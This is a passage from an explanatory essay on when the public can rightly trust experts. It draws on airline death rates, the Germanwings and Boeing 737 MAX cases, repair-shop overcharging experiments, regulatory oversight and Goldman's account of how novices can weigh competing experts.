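Two years later the American aviation regulator and the space agency NASA set up a system that lets any pilot, controller or mechanic report a near miss. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and the regulator normally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Taxpayers pay for the system, and the public gives up the chance to punish some rule-breaking. The reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

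Passengers eventually pay for most of these safeguards through fares and taxes, but the consequences of admitting to an illness fall mainly on the pilot.

### What the death rate tells a passenger

The best evidence that the safeguards work together is how rarely passengers die. Arnold Barnett of MIT and his former student Jan Reig Torra estimated the risk of death per boarding for each decade since 1968. MIT News reports their figures in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The last column below converts each risk into the average number of years someone could take one flight a day before dying in a crash or an attack.

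| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding | Years of daily flights per death |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 960 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2,100 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 3,600 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 7,400 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 22,000 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 38,000 |

The risk has fallen by about 7 per cent a year, halving every decade, and is now about one thirty-ninth of what it was in the first period. The figures include deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents, but not deaths from Covid-19 caught on board, which the study estimated separately.

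Barnett prefers this measure because it answers the question a passenger would ask. In *World Airline Safety* (2015) he explains it as the chance that the owner of a randomly chosen boarding pass did not survive the flight. Deaths per mile would make long flights look safer than short ones, because much of the danger comes during take-off and landing. Counting fatal accidents would treat a crash that killed one passenger the same as one that killed everybody on board.

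A passenger could not work out this risk from her own experience. Suppose she has taken 1,000 flights and landed safely every time. The chance of that would be 99.7 per cent at the 1970s level of risk and 99.99 per cent at the recent level. Because these chances are almost equal, she can learn next to nothing from her safe landings about which risk she faces.

People can tell the risk of flying in the 1970s from the risk in 2018–2022 by looking at worldwide deaths. With 5 billion passengers a year, the 1970s risk would mean about 14,000 deaths a year, and the 2018–2022 risk about 365. ICAO recorded 387 deaths in 2025, including some people on the ground.

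A passenger could not learn how safe flying is by inspecting the pilot. Even an experienced examiner who watched one flight would probably see a normal landing and learn little about the mechanics, controllers and designers. The death rate for air travel reflects everyone's work, including how well they work together. The passenger doesn't need to know who deserves the credit, because she relies on all of them. She does have to trust the people who count the deaths, but an airline crash is hard to hide from relatives and reporters.

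A single year's death toll is a poor guide to safety. ICAO (2025) counted 72 deaths in 2023 and 296 in 2024, before the 387 in 2025. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but one of those four killed 260 people. IATA, which covers a somewhat different set of flights, counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board in 2025. ICAO counts only scheduled flights.

Averages also combine countries with very different levels of risk. Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–2022, the risk was about 1 in 80 million in each of the two safer groups, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil. In the remaining countries, it was 36.5 times as high as in the safest group.

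Passengers can use differences in airlines' safety records to choose between them. In 2025 IATA's members had 0.72 accidents per million flights, while other airlines had 3.09. Most of these accidents killed nobody. IATA also has an interest in making its members look good. Many members are large airlines from well-regulated countries, so membership may be a sign of safety without causing it.

### Why sharing the danger is not enough

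Many passengers would probably give a simpler reason for trusting the pilot, that he will die too if the aircraft crashes. Shared fate means that the expert suffers the same harm as the layperson if the work goes wrong. It answers part of Guerrero's worry about experts who gain by deceiving people. A surgeon may earn money from an unnecessary operation, but a pilot has nothing to gain from pretending that an icy wing is safe. Shared fate also works without an inspector, on a remote airstrip as well as at a large airport. A pilot may have more to fear than the passengers, because he flies far more often.

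Shared fate cannot explain why flying is far safer today than in 1970, because pilots shared their passengers' fate then too. It gives pilots a reason to be careful, but it doesn't teach them to recover from a stall or notice that they have misread a chart. The KLM captain in the Tenerife collision did not want to die, but he mistakenly believed the runway was clear.

The risk of dying in a crash also does not restrain people who stay on the ground. Mechanics, controllers, airline managers and aircraft designers, such as those of the Boeing 737 MAX, can all cause a crash without being on board. Yet passengers have good reason to rely on controllers and mechanics, because the death rate includes deaths caused by their mistakes. Trust can therefore be well founded even when experts do not share the passengers' risk.

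Shared fate protects passengers only if the pilot wants to live. The Germanwings co-pilot had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009. The authorities later allowed him to fly on a medical certificate that would become invalid if the depression returned. In December 2014, about five months after his last medical renewal, his symptoms returned. He saw several doctors, and two weeks before the crash one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. None of the doctors told Germanwings or the authorities, and he did not give the airline all of his sick notes.

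Most of the safeguards gave no warning. The pilot's licence was in order, he had renewed his A320 rating five months earlier, and his medical certificate looked valid. Gulf Times reported that, according to the BEA, none of the pilots who had flown with him had raised concerns about his mental state. They had sat beside him for hours, but they were watching for flying errors, and he flew competently.

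The captain left the cockpit at about half past ten local time. Within 30 seconds of the door opening, the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He did not respond to the controllers, the cockpit buzzer, or the knocking and later violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit the mountainside about ten minutes after it began to descend, killing all 150 people on board. A second pilot is meant to be a safeguard, but the captain could not get back in to intervene because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out.

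The BEA said the co-pilot might have stayed silent partly because he probably feared losing his right to fly. He also had no insurance specifically covering lost income if he became unfit. German rules did not make clear to doctors when public safety outweighed a patient's confidentiality. Stricter medical examinations alone could make things worse by giving ill pilots more reason to avoid doctors or lie to them. The BEA therefore also recommended support programmes for pilots and measures to soften the consequences of losing a licence. Since 2021, European rules have required airlines to give their pilots access to a support programme and to assess them psychologically before they start flying for the airline.

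### The two-person cockpit rule

Three days after the crash, Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended keeping two crew members, at least one of them a qualified pilot, in the cockpit at all times. If one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant who could open the door, though not fly the aircraft, would take his place. The recommendation, in the bulletin *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), was temporary and not binding, but many airlines followed it.

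In August 2016, after talks with the industry, EASA relaxed its advice that two authorised people should always be in the cockpit (RTÉ, 2016). It now asked each airline to assess the risks and, as *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016) noted, let it decide whether to keep the rule. German airlines dropped the rule the following year, arguing that it created new risks because the crew had to open the door for longer and more people needed access to the cockpit. EASA has since reinstated its original recommendation.

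Deliberate crashes are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to show who was right. A flight attendant in the cockpit might have saved Flight 9525 by deterring the co-pilot or letting the captain back in. But another person's presence is no guarantee. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 fell from 29,000 feet, killing all 132 people on board. According to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026), recorder data show that the engines' fuel levers were moved to "cutoff" during the cruise. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026) describes signs of a fight in the cockpit. This evidence points to a deliberate act, but China has not published a final report, and the data came out only because of an American freedom of information request.

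The China Eastern crash accounted for 123 of the 153 passenger deaths in Barnett and Reig Torra's two safer groups of countries between 2018 and 2022. Without it, the risk there would have been about 1 in 400 million instead of 1 in 80 million. If the crash was deliberate, most of the deaths in these countries came from an act that shared fate could not deter. As other causes of death become rarer, deliberate crashes make up a larger share of the remaining risk, even if they are very rare.

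When a final crash report is late, the cause can remain unknown. In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. According to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026), the preliminary report found that both fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" but did not establish why. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denied doing so. At the end of November 2026 the final report was still unpublished, and an Indian pilots' federation was asking investigators to examine the aircraft's history of electrical faults, according to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*. Until investigators settle the cause, nobody can say whether airlines should look harder at pilots or at wiring.

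### When trust in experts is well founded

Flying suits this kind of trust unusually well, for four reasons. Nearly everyone involved agrees that the main aim is to arrive alive. Airlines make about 38 million flights a year, enough for even a very small risk to show up. Anyone can recognize a crash without understanding aircraft. And investigators can often learn a lot within days, so regulators and airlines can act before many more crews make the same mistake. After the Germanwings crash, for example, investigators read the voice recorder the next day.

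Surgery meets these conditions only in part. Most patients want to survive and recover, but they may disagree about what counts as a good result. An operation for prostate cancer may prolong a man's life but leave him incontinent, and some men would rather accept the risk of the cancer. A country's surgeons perform enough hip replacements and cataract operations to produce useful averages, but one surgeon's results are much harder to interpret.

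Suppose two surgeons each perform 200 operations a year, and one loses 2 per cent of patients on average while the other loses 4 per cent. In a typical year, the better surgeon will have four deaths and the worse surgeon eight. But in about one year in nine the better surgeon will have seven or more, and in about three years in ten the worse surgeon will have six or fewer. It may take several years to tell them apart from their death counts, and by then the worse surgeon will have lost many more patients.

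Surgical failures are also harder to recognise than failures in aviation. Healthy people do not normally die on a flight, but very ill people do die after good operations, so a surgeon who accepts the hardest cases may have the worst death rate. Statisticians can adjust for how ill the patients were, but only as well as the hospital's records allow. Bleeding shows up quickly, but an artificial hip may take ten years to wear out. An unnecessary operation that goes smoothly may not look like a failure. Patients therefore have better reason to trust a surgical team's skill at a common operation than its advice to operate.

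Economic forecasters are harder to judge by their record than pilots are. There is an agreed test, which is whether a growth forecast comes close to the growth that follows. But there are only four quarters a year to forecast, and a country may go a decade without a recession, so forecasters get few chances to show that they can predict one. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked economists at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. Some economists had warned of a crisis, but one correct warning is weak evidence of skill, because someone who predicts a crisis every year will eventually be right.

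Even a wrong forecast may not show that the forecaster was incompetent. If a central bank cuts interest rates because economists expect a recession, the cut may prevent the recession and make a good warning look like a mistake. A war or an epidemic can also ruin a sensible forecast. Statisticians revise growth figures for years, so the measured error may shrink or grow long after the forecast. People who forecast next month's inflation work in conditions closer to those in aviation, because they learn the result within weeks and have to try again every month. A good record on these forecasts is some reason to trust a forecaster about next month's inflation, but much less reason to trust the same person about the next recession.

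## How regulators and markets watch experts on the public's behalf

When results show little about an expert's work, as is often the case in surgery and forecasting, the public needs others, such as inspectors, insurers, competitors and courts, to watch the experts. Reed and Reed (2022), in *Expert Authority in Crisis*, describe the traditional arrangement as an unwritten contract in which the state gives experts a good deal of freedom in their own fields and the experts protect the public in return. Even under such a contract, someone has to check whether the experts are protecting the public.

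### Sellers who diagnose and treat

When someone takes a broken computer to a repair shop, the same technician usually decides what is wrong, repairs it and writes the bill. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality or necessity even after receiving it. A diner, by contrast, can judge a restaurant meal after a few bites. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of credence goods in 1973.

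Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer reviewed the theory in 2006 and distinguished three ways to cheat the buyer. Suppose a computer keeps crashing because of one faulty memory module. A technician who replaces the whole motherboard is overtreating, which means selling the customer more than she needs. One who reinstalls the software and leaves the faulty module in place is undertreating. One who replaces the module in half an hour and bills for three hours is overcharging. The customer will probably discover undertreatment, because the computer will crash again. After overtreatment or overcharging, the computer works, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

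Researchers can measure this kind of cheating only if they know what the right repair was. In a field experiment published in 2016, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter knew because they had caused the fault themselves. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes how they sent secret shoppers to 61 Austrian repair shops. The shoppers all used the same script and brought computers with the same memory fault, but half of them said they had insurance for the repair. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80 per cent higher with it, mostly because the shops added working hours and parts.

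Because the fault was identical, the insured customers cannot have needed more work. A few shops recommended replacing the whole machine, but they did this about equally often in both groups, and some of them may have been incompetent. The experiment measures only the effect of insurance, so the shops may have padded the €70 bills a little too. Insurance probably had such a large effect because the customer was not paying and so had no reason to object to the price, and the insurer had never seen the computer.

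Taxi drivers in Athens also seem to have adjusted their cheating to what the passenger could check. Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers took longer detours with passengers who appeared not to know the city. If a passenger also seemed not to know the local fares, the driver was about 15 percentage points more likely to manipulate the bill.

Markets can sometimes prevent cheating without an inspector. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that if customers can see which repair a shop has done, and the shop earns the same profit on each kind, it gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. A shop that makes €30 on either a memory module or a motherboard has no financial reason to lie about which one the customer needs. If it makes €90 on the motherboard, a dishonest technician will often recommend replacing one that works. But few customers know a shop's profit margins, and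 many could not tell a new motherboard from the old one.

### When a penalty deters cheating

A regulator can try to make cheating unprofitable. For someone who cares only about money, it does not pay to cheat if:

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

If a technician gains €200 by cheating and has a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty must be at least €4,000 to offset the gain, because 5 per cent of €4,000 is €200. On average, a €1,000 penalty would cost him only €50 each time he cheated, leaving him €150 ahead.

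The chance of detecting cheating depends on how often inspectors look and how often they recognise it. Suppose an inspector examines 5 per cent of repairs. If she recognises every fraud, a penalty of €4,000 is enough to deter cheating. If she recognises only one in ten, the chance of detection falls to 0.5 per cent and the penalty has to rise to €40,000. If nobody can recognise cheating, the chance of detection is zero, so no penalty will deter it and hiring more inspectors would not help. Regulators could plant faults in computers and cars, as the Austrian experimenters did, but they cannot create a heart defect in someone posing as a patient.

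Very large penalties also cause problems. A small shop that cannot pay €40,000 will go bankrupt whether the fine is €40,000 or €400,000. And an inspector who often misses fraud may also see it where there is none. If she mistakes one honest repair in ten for a fraud, honest technicians face the same expected penalty as dishonest ones, €200 per repair. Raising the fine would raise both penalties equally, so technicians would still have no financial reason to be honest. Deterrence depends on how much more likely cheats are to be punished than honest people, and only someone who understands the work can make that difference large.

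### Routine inspection and complaints

Regulators can look for problems themselves or wait for people to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms" in its account of how the US Congress oversees government agencies. On a patrol, legislators check a sample of an agency's work for problems. With fire alarms, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and step in when someone does.

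McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a legislature that rarely inspects anything may still be doing its job, because relying on complaints is often more efficient. The people affected do most of the checking, at their own expense, and report what bothers them. On routine inspections, inspectors spend a lot of time examining work that nobody objects to. Regulators face the same choice when they oversee experts. A health authority can inspect hospital wards or wait for patients to complain, and most authorities do some of each.

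But people complain only if they notice a harm, connect it with the expert and think complaining is worth the trouble. A patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation notices no harm. If lead in tap water harms a child, her parents are unlikely to suspect the waterworks when she later struggles at school. When a frail patient dies after a badly performed operation, the family may attribute the death to his age.

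Others notice a problem and still keep quiet. A company that overcharges a million customers by €2 each makes €2 million, but hardly anyone will spend an afternoon trying to get €2 back. An insured customer has even less reason to complain, because the insurer pays. People who will need the same expert again may not want to annoy him. Crozier suspected this of the machine operators in the French tobacco factories.

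Complaints also do not reveal dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. If a new aircraft has a hidden design fault, passengers will have nothing to complain about until it crashes. Someone who understands aircraft design has to find the fault by inspection before then.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a model that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved in March 2017. Much of what the public knows about that approval comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

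The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically pushed the nose down if it appeared to be pointing too high. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times.

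Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on a flight the day before the crash. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out this step, so the next crew did not know about it.

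The House committee traced Boeing's silence largely to the cost of training. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and an option on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

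In 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact", and decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

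The FAA knew so little partly because it had delegated most of the checking to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees, known as "authorised representatives", checked on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs met the rules. Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, so there were more than 60 representatives for each engineer. The FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

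Some of these representatives knew about the dangers. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will react within four seconds. At least four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off. In 2016 someone at Boeing raised a concern about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and colleagues explained it away.

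The representatives often had no legal duty to pass such things on, and they had reasons not to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Under an older system, designated engineers had dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. After a reorganisation that began in 2005, Boeing managers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. The specialists had far fewer questions to answer, but they also heard less.

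Even Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX, who approved the 2016 redesign, had to trust other people's accounts of it. He told the committee that he had relied on the programme's engineers and had not known that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Hardwig's 99 physicists depended on one another in the same way, but they had less to gain from leaving a colleague uninformed.

The FAA's fines were too small to change Boeing's calculations. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of earlier safety cases, and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Those cases were about other matters, but they suggest the size of fine Boeing could expect. Even if Boeing had been sure of a $36 million fine, that would have been much less than the $200 million at stake with Southwest. The crashes eventually cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but the threat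 of such a loss deters only people who think it might happen, and MCAS's designers assumed that pilots would cope. The rewards for keeping to the schedule came sooner. After the MAX's first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer stock options for meeting it.

Republicans on the committee called its account "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification followed the rules. But the most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records. A technical review commissioned by the FAA, with experts from several countries' aviation authorities, also concluded that the agency could not independently assess Boeing's work on MCAS. The committee's staff pointed out that if the certification did follow the rules, the rules allowed an aircraft that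 crashed twice in five months.

### What changed after the crashes

The MAX did not carry passengers in the United States again until the end of 2020. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time they show too steep an angle. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs. It also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it bars managers from interfering with those employees' work. Congress still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, because the agency could not have certified aircraft otherwise.

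The courts dealt with Boeing slowly. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and about $244 million was a criminal fine. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could build and sent more inspectors to its factories. The Justice Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, but later made a new agreement with the company, worth about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. A judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025.

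The FAA has also begun to trust Boeing with more of the checking again. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began issuing these certificates in alternate weeks.

### Watchers who learn from the watched

Regulators delegate partly because of money, but also because the people who designed a new aircraft know the most about it. An official who wants to understand it has to learn from them or from years in a similar job. Hiring from the industry gives a regulator more knowledgeable staff, but they may then be inspecting former colleagues or companies they hope to work for later.

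Companies also help decide how the government supervises them. In 2012 the FAA set up a committee to review how it certified aircraft. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on delegation co-chaired it, and the changes that followed included more delegation. Few people outside the industry would have known enough to give useful advice, so this need not have been a conspiracy. But in a 2020 survey of FAA staff, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons", and 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency did not delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

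Citizens who cannot judge an engineer need an inspector, but they cannot judge the inspector either, and appointing someone to inspect the inspector only repeats the problem. Each extra layer helps only if it can catch what the others miss. Suppose the company's engineers, a regulator and an outside reviewer each miss one design fault in ten. If they work independently, only 1 fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the regulator and the reviewer just read the company's test reports, they will miss whatever the engineers missed, and 100 in 1,000 will get through. The FAA's checking of MCAS was closer to the second case.

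*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a dispute among political scientists over how serious this problem is. Some assume that officials will systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating to them amounts to giving up control. Others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. The MAX case fits neither assumption well. Several of Boeing's representatives asked the right questions, so not all the experts were trying to mislead. The FAA's oversight was extensive on paper, but the agency did not get the answers. Delegation seems to work only when the overseer can also hear from someone who understands the work and has no reason to hide its faults.

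### Where else the public can get its information

Rival experts can scrutinize other experts' work, because they have the necessary knowledge and sometimes a reason to expose mistakes. In 2019, for example, aviation authorities in China, the European Union and Canada grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, which made it hard for the FAA to keep insisting that the aircraft was safe.

Competition helps less when someone needs a computer repaired. In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) tested whether repair shops treated customers better when the customers revealed a second opinion from another expert. Doing so did not increase the share of computers successfully repaired or lower the average price. A customer with two quotes can still choose the cheaper one, but she will not know whether it is for the right repair.

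Companies can also pay for rival experts. *Citizen Knowledge* (Herzog, 2024) describes how the tobacco industry sought out the few scientists who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer and gave them large sums of money. It especially wanted famous ones, including Nobel Prize winners from unrelated fields. Journalists felt obliged to report both sides, and the industry delayed regulation for decades. When two experts disagree in public, a layperson may not be able to tell whether one is exposing an error or has been paid to disagree.

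Legal liability makes experts pay for the harm they cause, and nobody has to understand their work in advance. A repair shop that must refund customers whose computers still crash has little reason to skimp on repairs. But liability does not discourage unnecessary work, and may encourage it. A doctor who fears a lawsuit can protect himself by ordering another scan. Victims also have to discover the harm and prove who caused it, usually with another expert's help. And when a large company loses in court, its shareholders pay, while the managers responsible may have left.

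Whistleblowers understand the work and can speak up before anyone is hurt. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson testified that when they met five weeks later, he said the military would stop production over problems like these, and the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production, and the Lion Air aircraft crashed three months after the meeting. Pierson was worried about the quality of work in the factory, not about MCAS, so acting on his warning might not have prevented the crash.

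His case shows how little a whistleblower can do if he can only complain to his employer. The 2020 Act gave legal protection to manufacturers' employees who report safety problems. Those who do may still lose friends and promotions, and the officials who hear them need enough expertise to tell a serious warning from a mistaken one.

A public investigation can force people to disclose what they know. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews, and whistleblowers gave it further documents, including Boeing's survey about undue pressure. The investigation also turned a technical question into one laypeople could answer. Very few citizens could check the MCAS software, but anyone can understand that a test pilot called a result catastrophic and that nobody told the regulator.

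Such investigations are slow, expensive and often political, and they usually start only after a disaster. The committee began its work within days of the second crash, by which time 346 people had died. Small overcharges, such as a repair bill that is €56 too high, will not lead to hearings, although Kerschbamer and colleagues cite estimates that dishonest repairs, treatments and taxi rides together cost the public billions a year.

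## How a layperson can judge an expert without sharing the expertise

Public investigations come too late for someone who has to decide today which of two experts to believe. A juror, for example, may hear one doctor testify that a drug caused a patient's stroke and another that it did not. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

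Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form. A novice listens to two people who both claim to be experts and who contradict each other. He has no opinion on the subject, or none he trusts, and he cannot become an expert before he has to make up his mind. Hardwig thought it rational to rely on experts, but he also called this trust blind. Goldman objects that a novice can sometimes have reasons to trust one expert more than the other, and he suggests five possible sources of them:

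- the arguments the two experts give
- the agreement of other experts
- credentials and ratings from people who know the field
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

All five can help, and all five can mislead.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

A novice can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people with the expertise can tell whether they are true. But the novice can watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the best explanation may be that the first knows more.

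Goldman admits that this is a delicate test, because polished speakers and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Grundmann, in the chapter *Experts*, gives it almost no weight, because a quack may answer objections as quickly as a real expert, and a novice needs expertise to tell which answers are good. Grundmann is probably right about fluent answers, but a failure to answer is more revealing, because a novice can notice it without understanding the subject.

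Credentials show that people in a field once examined someone and were satisfied, so they are only as reliable as the field itself. Astrologers and alchemists also trained successful pupils, as Grundmann points out. Credentials can also go out of date. Peter Duesberg made his name as a virologist and later denied that HIV causes AIDS. In a public dispute, the experts on both sides often have good credentials, so comparing them does little to help a layperson choose.

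An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. The study found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations and 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. This gap could arise without anyone lying, because companies may mostly fund analyses of drugs they expect to do well. But if 19 out of 20 company-funded analyses do not reach an unfavourable conclusion, a hospital learns very little from another such result.

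Knowing that an expert has a stake in the outcome does not help much when the opposing expert has one too, as when each side in a lawsuit pays its own witness. An expert with a stake may also be right. The hardest case for a layperson is a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for grants may all exaggerate the strength of their results, and nobody in the field would have much reason to say so.

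### How much agreement is worth

A novice who cannot choose between two experts might consult others and go with the majority. How much this helps depends on whether the experts reached their opinions independently.

Suppose the novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that experts answer questions of this kind correctly 80 per cent of the time. An expert then has an 80 per cent chance of endorsing the claim if it is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Bayes' rule says how far her endorsement should move him:

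new odds = old odds × (chance of her endorsement if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

The old odds are 1 to 1, and 80 divided by 20 is 4, so the new odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If a second expert has investigated the claim separately and also endorses it, the novice multiplies by 4 again. The odds become 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent.

Suppose that the second person believes whatever the first one does. She will endorse the claim whether it is true or false, so the novice multiplies by 1 and stays at 80 per cent. A thousand such followers would make no difference. Goldman shows that a follower who repeats the first person's views only 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing, provided that she is as likely to repeat them when he is wrong as when he is right.

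Many experts partly copy their colleagues and partly think for themselves. Suppose a second expert copies the first half the time and otherwise makes her own judgment, which is right 80 per cent of the time. She will agree with him 90 per cent of the time when he is right and 60 per cent of the time when he is wrong. If she agrees, the novice therefore multiplies the odds that he is right by 1.5.

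| Who endorses the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One expert and a follower | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One expert and a colleague who copies him half the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Two independent experts | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A majority can therefore be wrong more often than a minority. If a leader and ten followers endorse a claim and two independent experts reject it, the odds are 4 to 1 against the claim. Goldman says he would not expect a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

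Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but holds that a follower's agreement should sometimes count. For example, someone who chose her leader after comparing him with several rivals may have learned something about his reliability that the novice does not know. Coady also argues that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption.

The bigger practical difficulty is that a novice rarely knows which experts have copied others. Two experts who have never met may have learned the same mistake from the same teacher. Goldman thinks near-unanimity is still good evidence in a field whose members have reason to criticise one another. An expert who looks for flaws in a colleague's argument and finds none adds evidence for it, even though the idea was not hers. But when a field is split 60 to 40, Goldman thinks a novice usually knows too little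 about the experts' reliability and independence to side with the majority.

### Claims that anyone can check later

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's present claims would seem unable to judge her past ones either, and Goldman answers this objection with the example of an eclipse.

In 2000, an astronomer could work out whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, while ordinary people could only guess. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether the sky goes dark. The claim that there will be an eclipse is esoteric until then and afterwards becomes what Goldman calls exoteric, meaning that anyone can check it. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, laypeople can infer that she has some knowledge or method that they lack, even if they don't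 know what it is.

Repairs work the same way. A driver may not know why her car won't start, but she can hear the engine running after the mechanic has finished. This shows that the mechanic can fix cars, but not that he needed to replace every part on the bill. The Austrian computer shops exploited this weakness.

A novice also has to rule out luck. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten right in a row. If a thousand pundits all toss coins, at least one of them is more likely than not to manage it, and that pundit is the one the public will hear from. Luck is a much less plausible explanation when a question has very many possible answers. Goldman's examples are a doctor who picks an effective medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon.

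Once laypeople have identified a few real experts in this way, those experts can vouch for others, including the people they have trained. Track records therefore support some of the trust people place in credentials. But many novices cannot get access to track records. A juror, for example, is not allowed to research the witnesses' past results. Grundmann adds that historians, mathematicians and philosophers do not generally make predictions that outsiders could check, and that many scientific predictions come true only in a laboratory, where a layperson could not interpret the result.

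### Anderson's test for citizens

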